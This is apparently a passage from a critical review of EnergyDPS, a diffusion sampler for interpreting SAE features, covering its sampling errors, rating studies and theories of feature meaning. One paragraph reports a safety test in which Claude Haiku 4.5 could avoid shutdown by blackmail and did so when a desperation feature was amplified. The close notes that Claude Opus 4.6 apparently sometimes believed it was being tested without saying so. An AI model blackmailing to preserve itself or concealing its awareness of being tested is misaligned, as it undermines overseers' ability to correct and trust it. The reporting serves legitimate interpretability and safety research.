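In the main text, Zhou and colleagues describe the proof as showing that EnergyDPS is a faithful sampler "under mild conditions". But the theorem is about the exact correction, which EnergyDPS doesn't use. They acknowledge this in the appendix, where they write that EnergyDPS "trades exactness for generality". They considered training another network to predict the exact correction, but each feature and each β would need its own, and an SAE can have thousands of features. That is a good practical reason for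 the shortcut, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

### How far the samples can miss

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculated the error for a simple case where the reference distribution is a single Gaussian cluster and the reward falls with the square of the distance from a target point. Their version of the shortcut draws one possible clean image at random, whereas EnergyDPS uses the average clean image. In this case the two give the same push on average, because the spread of possible clean images doesn't depend on the noisy image.

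| Reward strength × original variance | Distance moved toward the target: exact | Shortcut | Variance remaining: exact | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

With strong guidance, the average sample overshoots the target, and the samples are far too alike. Averaging over more clean images helps very slowly, because the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the correction.

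Tuning the guidance to reach the right mean can still leave the wrong variance. In the middle row, we could weaken the shortcut until the samples moved 67% of the way. They would then keep 41% of the original variance instead of 33%, so they would be too varied rather than too similar. We therefore can't infer from a correct mean whether the variance is too high or too low.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also give an example with two equally common clusters and a flat penalty on one of them. When the penalty multiplied by the reward strength is 4, exact tilting puts 98% of samples in the better cluster. The shortcut puts 50% there because a flat penalty has no gradient to move samples. Generating four images and keeping the best raises this to 94%.

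SAE features could cause the same difficulty, since their activations are exactly zero on most images. If small changes to the clean estimate leave the activation at zero, guidance can't start. Guidance must have started for most of the features that Zhou and colleagues tested, because the images reached a high average activation. But if a feature responds to two unrelated things, the images might show only the one that is easier to reach from a blur.

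Burns and Fridovich-Keil tested DPS on restoration problems, using finite training sets so that they could approximate the correct answer as closely as they liked. DPS replaces all the possible clean images with their average, which discards information about their spread. As a result, it could give too much or too little weight to the measurement partway through, and it sometimes produced images that contradicted the measurement or had no support in the reference distribution. This happened even when the correct answers formed a single cluster, as long as the reference distribution had several clusters, which is surely true of ordinary photographs.

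A better generator wouldn't remove the error. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output of DPS is biased even when the model's score is exact, and that stopping guidance early adds further bias. The cap in EnergyDPS also switches guidance off where the exact method would continue, but it depends on activation rather than time, so the paper's calculation doesn't apply directly.

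The size of the error depends heavily on the data. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, tested DPS on artificial signals for which they could compute nearly exact answers. When they removed noise from the signals, the average of the DPS samples had about 3% more squared error than the best possible estimate if the signals had Gaussian jumps, and about twice the squared error of that estimate if the signals had occasional extreme jumps.

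*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on photographs, DPS behaved more like a search for the single most probable image than like sampling. The researchers used it to enlarge small ImageNet pictures by a factor of eight. Its samples looked good but varied much less than those of a model trained for the task. A valid score averages zero, and the unguided model came fairly close at 0.40. DPS averaged 5.86 at the guidance strength that gave good pictures. Weakening the guidance brought this down to 0.41 but made the pictures much worse.

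Zhou and colleagues criticize optimized images because optimization searches for the most probable image. Xu and colleagues' result shows that random noise in the procedure doesn't guarantee a representative sample. It doesn't prove that EnergyDPS also searches for the most probable image, because a small photograph nearly determines its enlargement, while an activation of 16 leaves most of an image undetermined.

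The starting noise can also affect the result. *ReGuidance* (2025) improves restorations by taking an existing solution, working backward to the noise that would have produced it, and running DPS again from that noise. In tests on filling in a large missing area, this made images from two of the three restoration methods more realistic.

In the four-Gaussian example, EnergyDPS samples were closer to p than samples from retrieval or regularized optimization with the same mean activation. The regularizer favored points higher up the plane, which weakens this evidence. The comparison also measured distance from p, but accuracy means closeness to the tilted distribution, which Zhou and colleagues could compute in that example.

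More accurate samplers exist. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) studies sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many images in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. This can move images between clusters without using a gradient, but it requires generating many images at once. For single clusters, Dandapanthula and Boffi propose weakening the guidance while the clean image is still uncertain, which requires no extra computation.

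### Do the activations have the right spread?

We could test EnergyDPS without knowing β, because exact tilting changes probabilities exponentially with activation. If we divide the share of tilted images at each activation level by the share of ordinary images at that level, the logarithm of the ratio should rise linearly with activation, with slope β. Comparing two samples tilted at different strengths should also give a straight line, with a slope equal to the difference between their β's.

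Zhou and colleagues generated three sets of 2,000 images for feature 81, which would suit this test. But they report only the mean activation of each set and the set's distance from unguided images, not the spread of activations. The distance grows with stronger guidance, but it would do so even if the sampler were inaccurate.

The spread matters because very different samples can have the same mean. Suppose feature 81 usually has an activation near 10 on ordinary pictures of hearts, near 0 on everything else, and almost never near 6. Tilting to a mean of 6.17, the lowest of the three, would give about 62% hearts and 38% unrelated images. A generator that pushes every image to the same level could give 2,000 faint or distorted hearts, all with activations near 6. People might find the second sample easier to interpret, but its distribution wouldn't be the feature's meaning under the smallest-shift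 definition. The cap makes the second kind of sample more likely because it stops pushing an image once its activation reaches the target.

### The tests on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues used 100 features from one layer of DINOv3 for their main comparison. They describe the features as random but also as "high-activation", so the results may not apply to weaker features.

The comparison methods were again MACO and DiffExplainer. MACO ran for 1,000 steps from random noise while keeping the activation stable under small changes to the image. DiffExplainer adjusted five artificial words in a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion. After tuning, average activations were similar, at 16.20 for EnergyDPS, 16.51 for MACO and 15.34 for DiffExplainer.

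On QualiCLIP, one of the programs that rate image quality, the advantage of EnergyDPS over MACO varied with the layer.

| Layer | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.719 | 0.444 | 0.353 |
| 20 (main comparison) | 0.579 | 0.423 | 0.326 |
| 25 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.317 |

These scores show that EnergyDPS makes better-looking pictures than its rivals at similar activations, except at layer 25, where it ties with MACO. As with the face generator, the scores don't measure whether the pictures explain the feature.

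The rating study comes closer to answering that question. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw a grid of four images for each feature and method, without knowing which method was used. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly they could see it, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
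| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

Every rater gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The paper's main table lists human averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the individual ratings average 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. With the recalculated averages, EnergyDPS still leads, but MACO moves ahead of DiffExplainer.

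EnergyDPS leads MACO by 0.86 points across all four raters, but by only 0.30 without Person 3, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score. We can be fairly confident that people prefer EnergyDPS, but four raters are too few to be confident about how much.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the descriptions varied, using a program that represents texts as lists of numbers. The variance was 0.251 for EnergyDPS, 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO. EnergyDPS's lower variance is encouraging, although vague descriptions such as "a textured surface" would also have low variance.

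### What the ratings reward

Images can share a clear theme without being a representative sample. If a generator produced four nearly identical pictures of a tennis ball, raters would see the theme and give them a 4. So the lack of variety that Xu and colleagues found in DPS could raise its rating.

An exact sampler could receive lower ratings. At a mean activation of 5.2, four images from the tilted distribution have only a 15% chance of all showing tennis and a 4% chance of all showing a ball. Most grids would contain at least one unrelated picture, and a rater looking for something common to all four images would score them lower. Zhou and colleagues used much higher activations, where unrelated pictures may be rarer, but we still can't tell from the rating whether the mixture is right.

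Zhou and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to rate the most obvious alternative, the real photographs with the highest activations. They used the top four ImageNet photographs to set the target activation and printed some of them beside the generated images. Since real photographs look natural, comparing the two would show whether the generated images add anything.

Computing time is a poor reason to leave photographs out. Zhou and colleagues report that searching ImageNet takes 4,252 seconds and generating an image takes 96. But a single search can record the activations of every feature, so searching for 100 features takes about 43 seconds per feature, while generating four images for one feature takes more than six minutes. A better argument for generating images, made in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, is that a dataset may not contain the most informative ones.

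A comparison with arbitrary directions in the network's activity would also help, because people find themes in those too, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with BERT. Zhou and colleagues did compare SAE features with single neurons, using GPT-5.4 as the only rater. It gave a score above 2.5 to 74 of 100 features and 28 of 100 neurons. The gap suggests that EnergyDPS doesn't make just any unit look meaningful, but even this rater found no clear theme in about a quarter of the features.

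The raters also didn't have to use their descriptions. If someone writes "heart shapes", we could show them new photographs and ask which ones activate the feature. This would test whether they had learned something about the feature rather than just about four pictures.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Earlier researchers tested optimized images this way. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimized images and 92% of the time after seeing real photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so the optimized images helped, but the simpler method of showing real photographs helped more.

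A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), used a harder task. People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and judged which copy would activate the unit more. Optimized images gave no overall advantage over other kinds of example, even though the task should favor them because they are supposed to isolate what causes the activation. Results depended much more on the unit than on the type of example, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

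Both studies tested older optimized images, which are less realistic than EnergyDPS's, so their results don't predict how well EnergyDPS would do. But they show that a method can seem more informative than photographs without helping people more, which is why the missing comparison with photographs matters.

Newer methods have tried to make optimized images more natural. VITAL (2025) aligns them with the distribution of real images. Zhou and colleagues classify both VITAL and MACO as activation maximization, but they didn't test VITAL. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimizes images for SAE features inside a diffusion model. For one feature, the images clearly showed a human figure at two of the three denoising stages where the feature was most active, and were plain at the other stage. The dataset examples for that feature also contained human figures. These comparisons suggest that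 a visualization can match the dataset examples for some features, but they don't measure whether it helps anyone predict activations.

Someone who controls the network can also make visualizations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues added circuits that behaved normally on photographs but sent optimized images along a different path, so those images showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the units did on photographs. EnergyDPS would be harder to mislead this way if its images were indistinguishable from photographs, but its guidance comes from blurred estimates of unfinished images. A circuit that detects those estimates could change the gradient without changing how the network responds to any photograph.

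## Whether a shifted distribution of inputs is a meaning

Suppose everyone agreed on the reference distribution, the activation score, the constraint and the target, and we had a perfect sampler that could draw as many images as we liked from the tilted distribution. Under the smallest-shift definition, this distribution is the feature's meaning. But a distribution over images is an unusual thing to call a meaning, and it is unclear what we would know once we had it.

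### The tilted distribution restates the activations

The proof that the tilted distribution t is the smallest shift relied on the identity

log( t(x) / p(x) ) = β s(x) − log Z.

We can also use the identity to work back from the distributions to the activations. Here is the tennis example at a mean activation of 5.2.

| Kind of image | p | t | t / p | log(t / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball on a court | 0.02 | 0.453 | 22.7 | 3.12 |
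| Empty court | 0.08 | 0.166 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Everything else | 0.90 | 0.380 | 0.42 | −0.86 |

In the last column, tennis balls are 3.98 above "everything else" and empty courts are 1.59 above it. These gaps are in the ratio 10 to 4, the same as the activations. Someone who knows p and t can therefore work out every activation up to a scale and an offset. If they also know β and the activation of one kind of image, they can work out all the activations exactly.

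This partly answers the worry about choosing a target. The distributions at means of 1.79 and 7.19 look very different, but either one, together with p, determines the activations and hence the other. Conditioning on "active" loses this information because it multiplies the probabilities of balls and empty courts by the same factor of 10, so we can't tell which activates the feature more. This difference may be the best argument for tilting over conditioning, although it doesn't single out KL divergence. With the rival divergence at η = 1, the ratios to p are 15.75, 6.41 and 0.19, and the first two exceed the third by amounts that are also in the ratio 10 to 4, without taking logarithms.

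However, we needed the activations to define t. Restating a function in another form explains it only if the new form is easier to understand, and nobody can work out t(x)/p(x) by looking at a photograph.

People can only look at a sample from t. Suppose someone sees 100 images and knows β and the ordinary frequencies of balls (2%), empty courts (8%) and everything else (90%). They could estimate how much more strongly the feature responds to empty courts than to other images, with a typical error of about 0.7 on a true difference of 4. But they would first have to sort the images into those three categories. They could equally sort them by color, camera angle or time of day, because the distribution doesn't determine which categories to use. Choosing them is the main part of explaining the feature. The resulting description, "tennis balls, and empty courts less strongly", is short enough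 to remember and lets people predict activations on new images, though it can be wrong.

Another recent method puts the restatement into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn a network's internal activity into text and another to rebuild the activity from that text. The second model can succeed only if the text preserves information about the activity. Training doesn't directly reward the text for being faithful or understandable, but the explanations became more informative as training went on. The method describes all of a network's activity on one input, not one feature across many inputs, so it doesn't compete directly with the smallest-shift definition. But it produces a description, which that definition leaves to the viewer.

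### Content as information

Philosophers have long tried to explain how a physical state, such as a brain state or an alarm call, can be about something. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and lower without the signal.

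In the tennis example, an activation of 10 carries the information that the image shows a tennis ball, and any activation above zero carries the information that it shows a court. The activation doesn't carry the information that a ball is yellow, because a fifth of the balls are orange. These statements all come from conditioning. Tilting can't produce the certainty that Dretske required, because for any finite β it leaves some probability on every image that p allows. For example, tilting to a mean activation of 5.2 gives a court a probability of only 0.62.

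Brian Skyrms's account in *Signals* (2010) is much closer to the smallest-shift definition. Skyrms defines a signal's informational content as the way it changes probabilities. He represents this content as a list with one number for each possible state of the world, the logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability given the signal to its probability before the signal. The amount of information in the signal is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

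The table gives these lists for several signals in the tennis example, with the tilted distribution for comparison.

| Source of the new probabilities | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation is 10 | 3.91 | −∞ | −∞ | 3.91 |
| The activation is 4 | −∞ | 2.53 | −∞ | 2.53 |
| The activation is above 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | −∞ | 2.30 |
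| The activation is 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Tilting to a mean of 5.2 | 3.12 | 0.73 | −0.86 | 1.21 |

The last row has the same form as the others, so a defender of the smallest-shift definition could present it as an application of Skyrms's account. That account doesn't depend on Kullback's or Jaynes's arguments about inference.

Skyrms gets new probabilities by conditioning on a signal that a sender actually sends, but conditioning on an activation level never gives the tilted distribution in the last row. We could get it by conditioning on an invented signal, such as a light that comes on for every tennis ball, about one in 11 empty courts and about one in 54 other images. These are the photographs we would keep when filtering a collection to get an exact sample from the tilted distribution. The network contains no such light, and its later layers instead receive an activation of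 10, 4 or 0, each of which has its own row in the table. The tilted distribution is the content of a noisier signal that we made up, and a different β would give a different light.

On Skyrms's account, a signal changes the probabilities of the receiver's acts as well as the probabilities of states of the world, so it has content about acts too. The smallest-shift definition includes no content about acts.

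### Whether a feature can be wrong

When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, we can call it a false alarm. If a feature represents tennis balls, it should also be able to misrepresent something else as a tennis ball. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a lemon on a green lawn, and the feature has an activation of 10 on it. We would like to call this a mistake.

Under the smallest-shift definition, the lemon can't count as a mistake, because the tilted distribution includes whatever the feature responds to. The lemon has the same activation as a ball, so tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Lemons make up about 0.2% of the tilted distribution, but they belong to the feature's meaning as much as the balls do.

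Skyrms's account has a similar difficulty. We might call a signal false when it occurs in a state that its content rules out, meaning the state's entry is −∞. But if a signal sometimes occurs in a state, that state has nonzero probability given the signal, so the content doesn't rule it out. Jonathan Birch made this objection in *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems* (2014). In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2018), Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao also argued that we need something richer than bare informational content when false content matters.

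Their remedies all draw on facts beyond the current probabilities. Dretske had earlier proposed that a signal acquires its content during a learning period, when it reliably carries the information, and can be false afterwards. On this view, the response to the lemon would be a mistake if the training data contained no lemons. If it contained some, the probability of a ball given an activation of 10 was only 0.995 even during training, which falls short of Dretske's standard.

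Birch looks instead at the nearest stable arrangement in which every state has its own signal. If a slightly better network would separate lemons from balls and keep the high activation for balls, then high activation in the present network means "ball", and responding that way to a lemon is an error. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao define "functional content" by how much each state helps to stabilize the use of a signal. For a network, we might ask which responses led training to keep the feature. If responding to balls improved the network's performance and responding to lemons didn't, the feature's content would concern balls.

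We can't answer these questions from p and s alone. Very rare images in the tilted distribution aren't necessarily errors. If we patched the smallest-shift definition to treat them as errors, we would also dismiss a rare trigger that someone had deliberately trained the network to detect.

### Sensitivity, specificity and use

Neuroscientists ask similar questions about brain activity. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence neuroscientists rely on into four kinds. A neural response is sensitive to a property if we can infer the property from the response, and specific to it if the property explains most of the variation in the response. It is invariant to other properties if they make no further difference to the response once we know the property of interest. It is functional if the brain uses the information.

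The first two, sensitivity and specificity, both use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Sensitivity is mutual information divided by the entropy (total uncertainty) of the property, and specificity is mutual information divided by the entropy of the response. Applying these formulas to the tennis feature gives the following.

| What the feature might represent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
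|---|---|---|
| Whether the image shows a tennis ball | 1 | 0.26 |
| Whether the image shows a court | 1 | 0.87 |
| Which of the three kinds of image it is | 1 | 1 |

The single yes-or-no property that scores highest on these measures is "court", because most of the variation in activation is between courts and everything else. The distribution tilted to a mean of 5.2 suggests "tennis ball" instead. The two answers differ because mutual information ignores the size of the activations. Mutual information would be the same if the feature had an activation of 4 on balls and 10 on empty courts. Tilting gives extra weight to large activations, which is right only if large activations matter more in the network.

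"Court" isn't a complete answer either, because among images of courts, the presence of a ball completely determines the activation. Someone viewing the tilted distribution would have to compare it with ordinary images to discover this.

Pohl and colleagues also allow for error. People who know little about trees may often misidentify a tree as a beech. Their representation's sensitivity to species is then well below 1, but it may still be more sensitive to species than to any other property. Similarly, the lemons would lower the feature's sensitivity to tennis balls only from 1 to about 0.994. "Tennis ball" can therefore remain a good description of an imperfect feature, although this doesn't explain what makes the response to a lemon wrong.

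Like the smallest shift, these three measures depend on which inputs we include. The fourth, functionality, concerns cause and effect. Pohl and colleagues give the example of activity that spills over from one brain area into another. The activity may carry a lot of information about a stimulus, but if nothing uses that information, the second area isn't functional as a representation. Researchers test for functionality by intervening. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, electrically stimulating neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion biased an animal's reports toward that direction.

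### One set of activations, several uses

Three networks could be identical up to the layer containing the tennis feature but differ in how later layers use it. The first uses it to raise the score of the label "tennis", the second uses it only to lower the score of "football", and in the third every connection out of the feature has a weight of zero. The reference distribution and the feature's activations are the same in all three, so the tilted distributions are the same at every β. The smallest-shift definition therefore gives the three features the same meaning, although the third has no effect on its network's output.

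This has happened in a real model. When Lim and colleagues adjusted only the decoders of GPT-2's features, the activations stayed fixed but the features' combined effect on nationality words changed sign.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are easy to confuse. Both are active when a language model reads a question about the color of grass. Their most strongly activating texts look similar, and the words they directly promote are all related to green. Suppressing one of them, which we can call the naming feature, changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other had no effect. That second feature is connected to later features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

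To see whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a particular question when suppressed. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the correct one's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
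|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With top examples alone, the ranking was hardly better than chance. Adding the connected features helped, but the correct feature was still often far from first place. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The researchers also picked groups whose top examples looked alike, so these results understate how useful top examples are for ordinary features.

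The same problem came up in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic examined several features related to desperation. The model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, but it usually recognized the scenario as a test and refused. Only one of the features led it to blackmail when amplified. Another feature had similar top examples and promoted similar words to that one, but its connections suggested that it was about describing a willingness to act rather than acting on it.

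A defender of the smallest-shift definition can fairly criticize relying on top examples. These features don't have identical activations, and a larger sample that included weaker activations might have revealed the hex codes. But even a better sample couldn't distinguish the three tennis networks.

### Describing a feature by its effects

Some researchers now describe features by their effect on a model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two such methods with the usual one, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score possible next words, which shows the words the feature would promote directly. The second amplifies the feature while the model reads random texts and records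 which words' scores change most. In each case, a language model turns the results into a short description.

They tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. For the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote, and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge then tried to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

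Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually did best on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the combination improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points. So information about a feature's effects can also help people describe what activates it.

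Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read pairs of input and output descriptions for 100 of this model's SAE features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two were more informative together. One such feature is active on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the descriptions.

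Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates each feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. Their example is a feature that responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a cat feature or a cuteness feature would miss half of what it does. The input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of the Gemma 2 2B features that had reliable descriptions of both.

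The agent's output descriptions scored 66.7% on 100 features, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method. The comparison favors the agent because it could revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds using the same scores. A second AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, matched 87.1% of the original judge's decisions on whether an output description passed.

The 70.7% is higher than the 59% of pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't classify as similar, but the two groups used different categories and selected features differently. Both results concern one small language model, so we shouldn't expect the same figures for DINOv3. But they show that the two ends of a feature often differ in practice.

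On the output side, the network itself can do the tilting. A language model turns the scores of possible next words into probabilities by taking exponentials and normalizing. Suppose "ball" has a probability of 1% and "court" 4%, and amplifying a feature adds 2 to the score of "ball", 1 to the score of "court" and nothing to the others. The probabilities become 6.5% and 9.6%. The new distribution is the old one tilted by the amounts added, so among all distributions with the same average of those amounts, it has the smallest KL divergence from the old one. The network's own arithmetic produces the exponential, and the size of the amplification sets β. This holds exactly only for a feature that adds directly to the final scores. Most features act through later layers, which can change their effects in complicated ways.

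DINOv3 outputs lists of numbers rather than words, so we would need another way to describe a feature's effects. We could train a classifier on DINOv3's output and see which labels change when we amplify the feature, or look at which later features respond. Zhou and colleagues interpret features of a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Each feature adds a direction to the predicted output. That direction is a starting point for describing the feature's effects, but the smallest-shift definition doesn't use it.

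### Input-side meaning as one part of the whole

Zhou and colleagues could reply that they set out to describe only the input side. It is legitimate to ask which images activate a feature, and an answer can be true without being complete. For some purposes, the input side also matters most. If an engineer wants an alarm that goes off when a feature is active, they need to know what will set it off, even if the network never uses the feature.

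The output side matters more to someone who plans to amplify or remove a feature. Some features can be interpreted only from that side at first, because nothing in the available data activates them. If p contains nothing that activates a feature, tilting can't reach any positive target, so the smallest-shift definition gives no answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 1,850 SAE features that other researchers had classified as "dead" because nothing in the available data activated them. They wrote new prompts using descriptions and words obtained from the features' effects, and activated 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activity and 9.1% of those in its other layers. In most cases, a single well-chosen word after the start-of-text marker was enough.

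The reply works if Zhou and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. But in their introduction they describe an explanation as mechanistically unfaithful when it fails "to reflect how the model behaves", while their formal definition of faithfulness requires only that the images activate the feature. By that definition, images for the tennis feature with no outgoing connections would be perfectly faithful, even though the feature has no influence on the model's behavior. It would be more accurate to describe what they measure as "what activates this feature" than as the feature's semantics.

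### What a claim should state

A claim based on a smallest shift should include the five choices that can change the result. The table shows them for the images of feature 81.

| Choice | Feature 81 |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | A diffusion model trained on ImageNet |
| Activation score | The 0.3 and 0.7 mixture of the largest and average activations |
| Constraint | An average over images in theory, with a cap on each image's activation in practice |
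| Level | Mean activations of 6.17, 10.28 and 16.17 |
| Sampler | EnergyDPS, with tuned guidance and an unknown β |

With these details, someone could say, "When EnergyDPS steers an ImageNet generator toward this score, the images suggest heart shapes." This claim is modest, and other researchers could check it. "Feature 81 represents hearts" is a stronger claim. It implies three things that each need their own test: that things other than hearts don't activate the feature, that the network uses it to process hearts, and that both would remain true for other kinds of images.

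One way to test a feature's description is to have people or AI models use it to predict activations on photographs they haven't seen. The photographs should include near misses, such as strawberries and heart-shaped leaves, because almost any description can separate hearts from parking lots. Liu and colleagues score descriptions this way for text. They measure the share of matching examples that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't, then take the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. If a description is so broad that only 50% of matching examples activate the feature, it scores 0.64 even when 90% of near misses don't activate it. To pass, a description must reach at least 80% on both shares.

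For the second, researchers can raise and lower the feature's activation, see what changes, and compare the results with those for similar-looking features. They should try several inputs, because if Anthropic's researchers had asked only about grass, they might have concluded that the hex-code feature does nothing. Amplification must also stay moderate, since a very large activation can disrupt the whole network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues controlled this by adjusting the amplification until the model's next-word probabilities had moved by a fixed KL divergence.

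For the third, they can repeat both tests on other datasets, including data like that in the intended use.

How much testing is enough depends on what someone will do with the result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures its progress by empirical feedback. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It once aimed mainly to break networks into understandable components, but now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

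Those tools work differently from EnergyDPS, so we can't infer from their record how reliable its images are. But researchers have checked the tools' readings in ways that nobody has yet checked EnergyDPS's images. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translated activity suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked findings like this with other interpretability techniques and with altered prompts.
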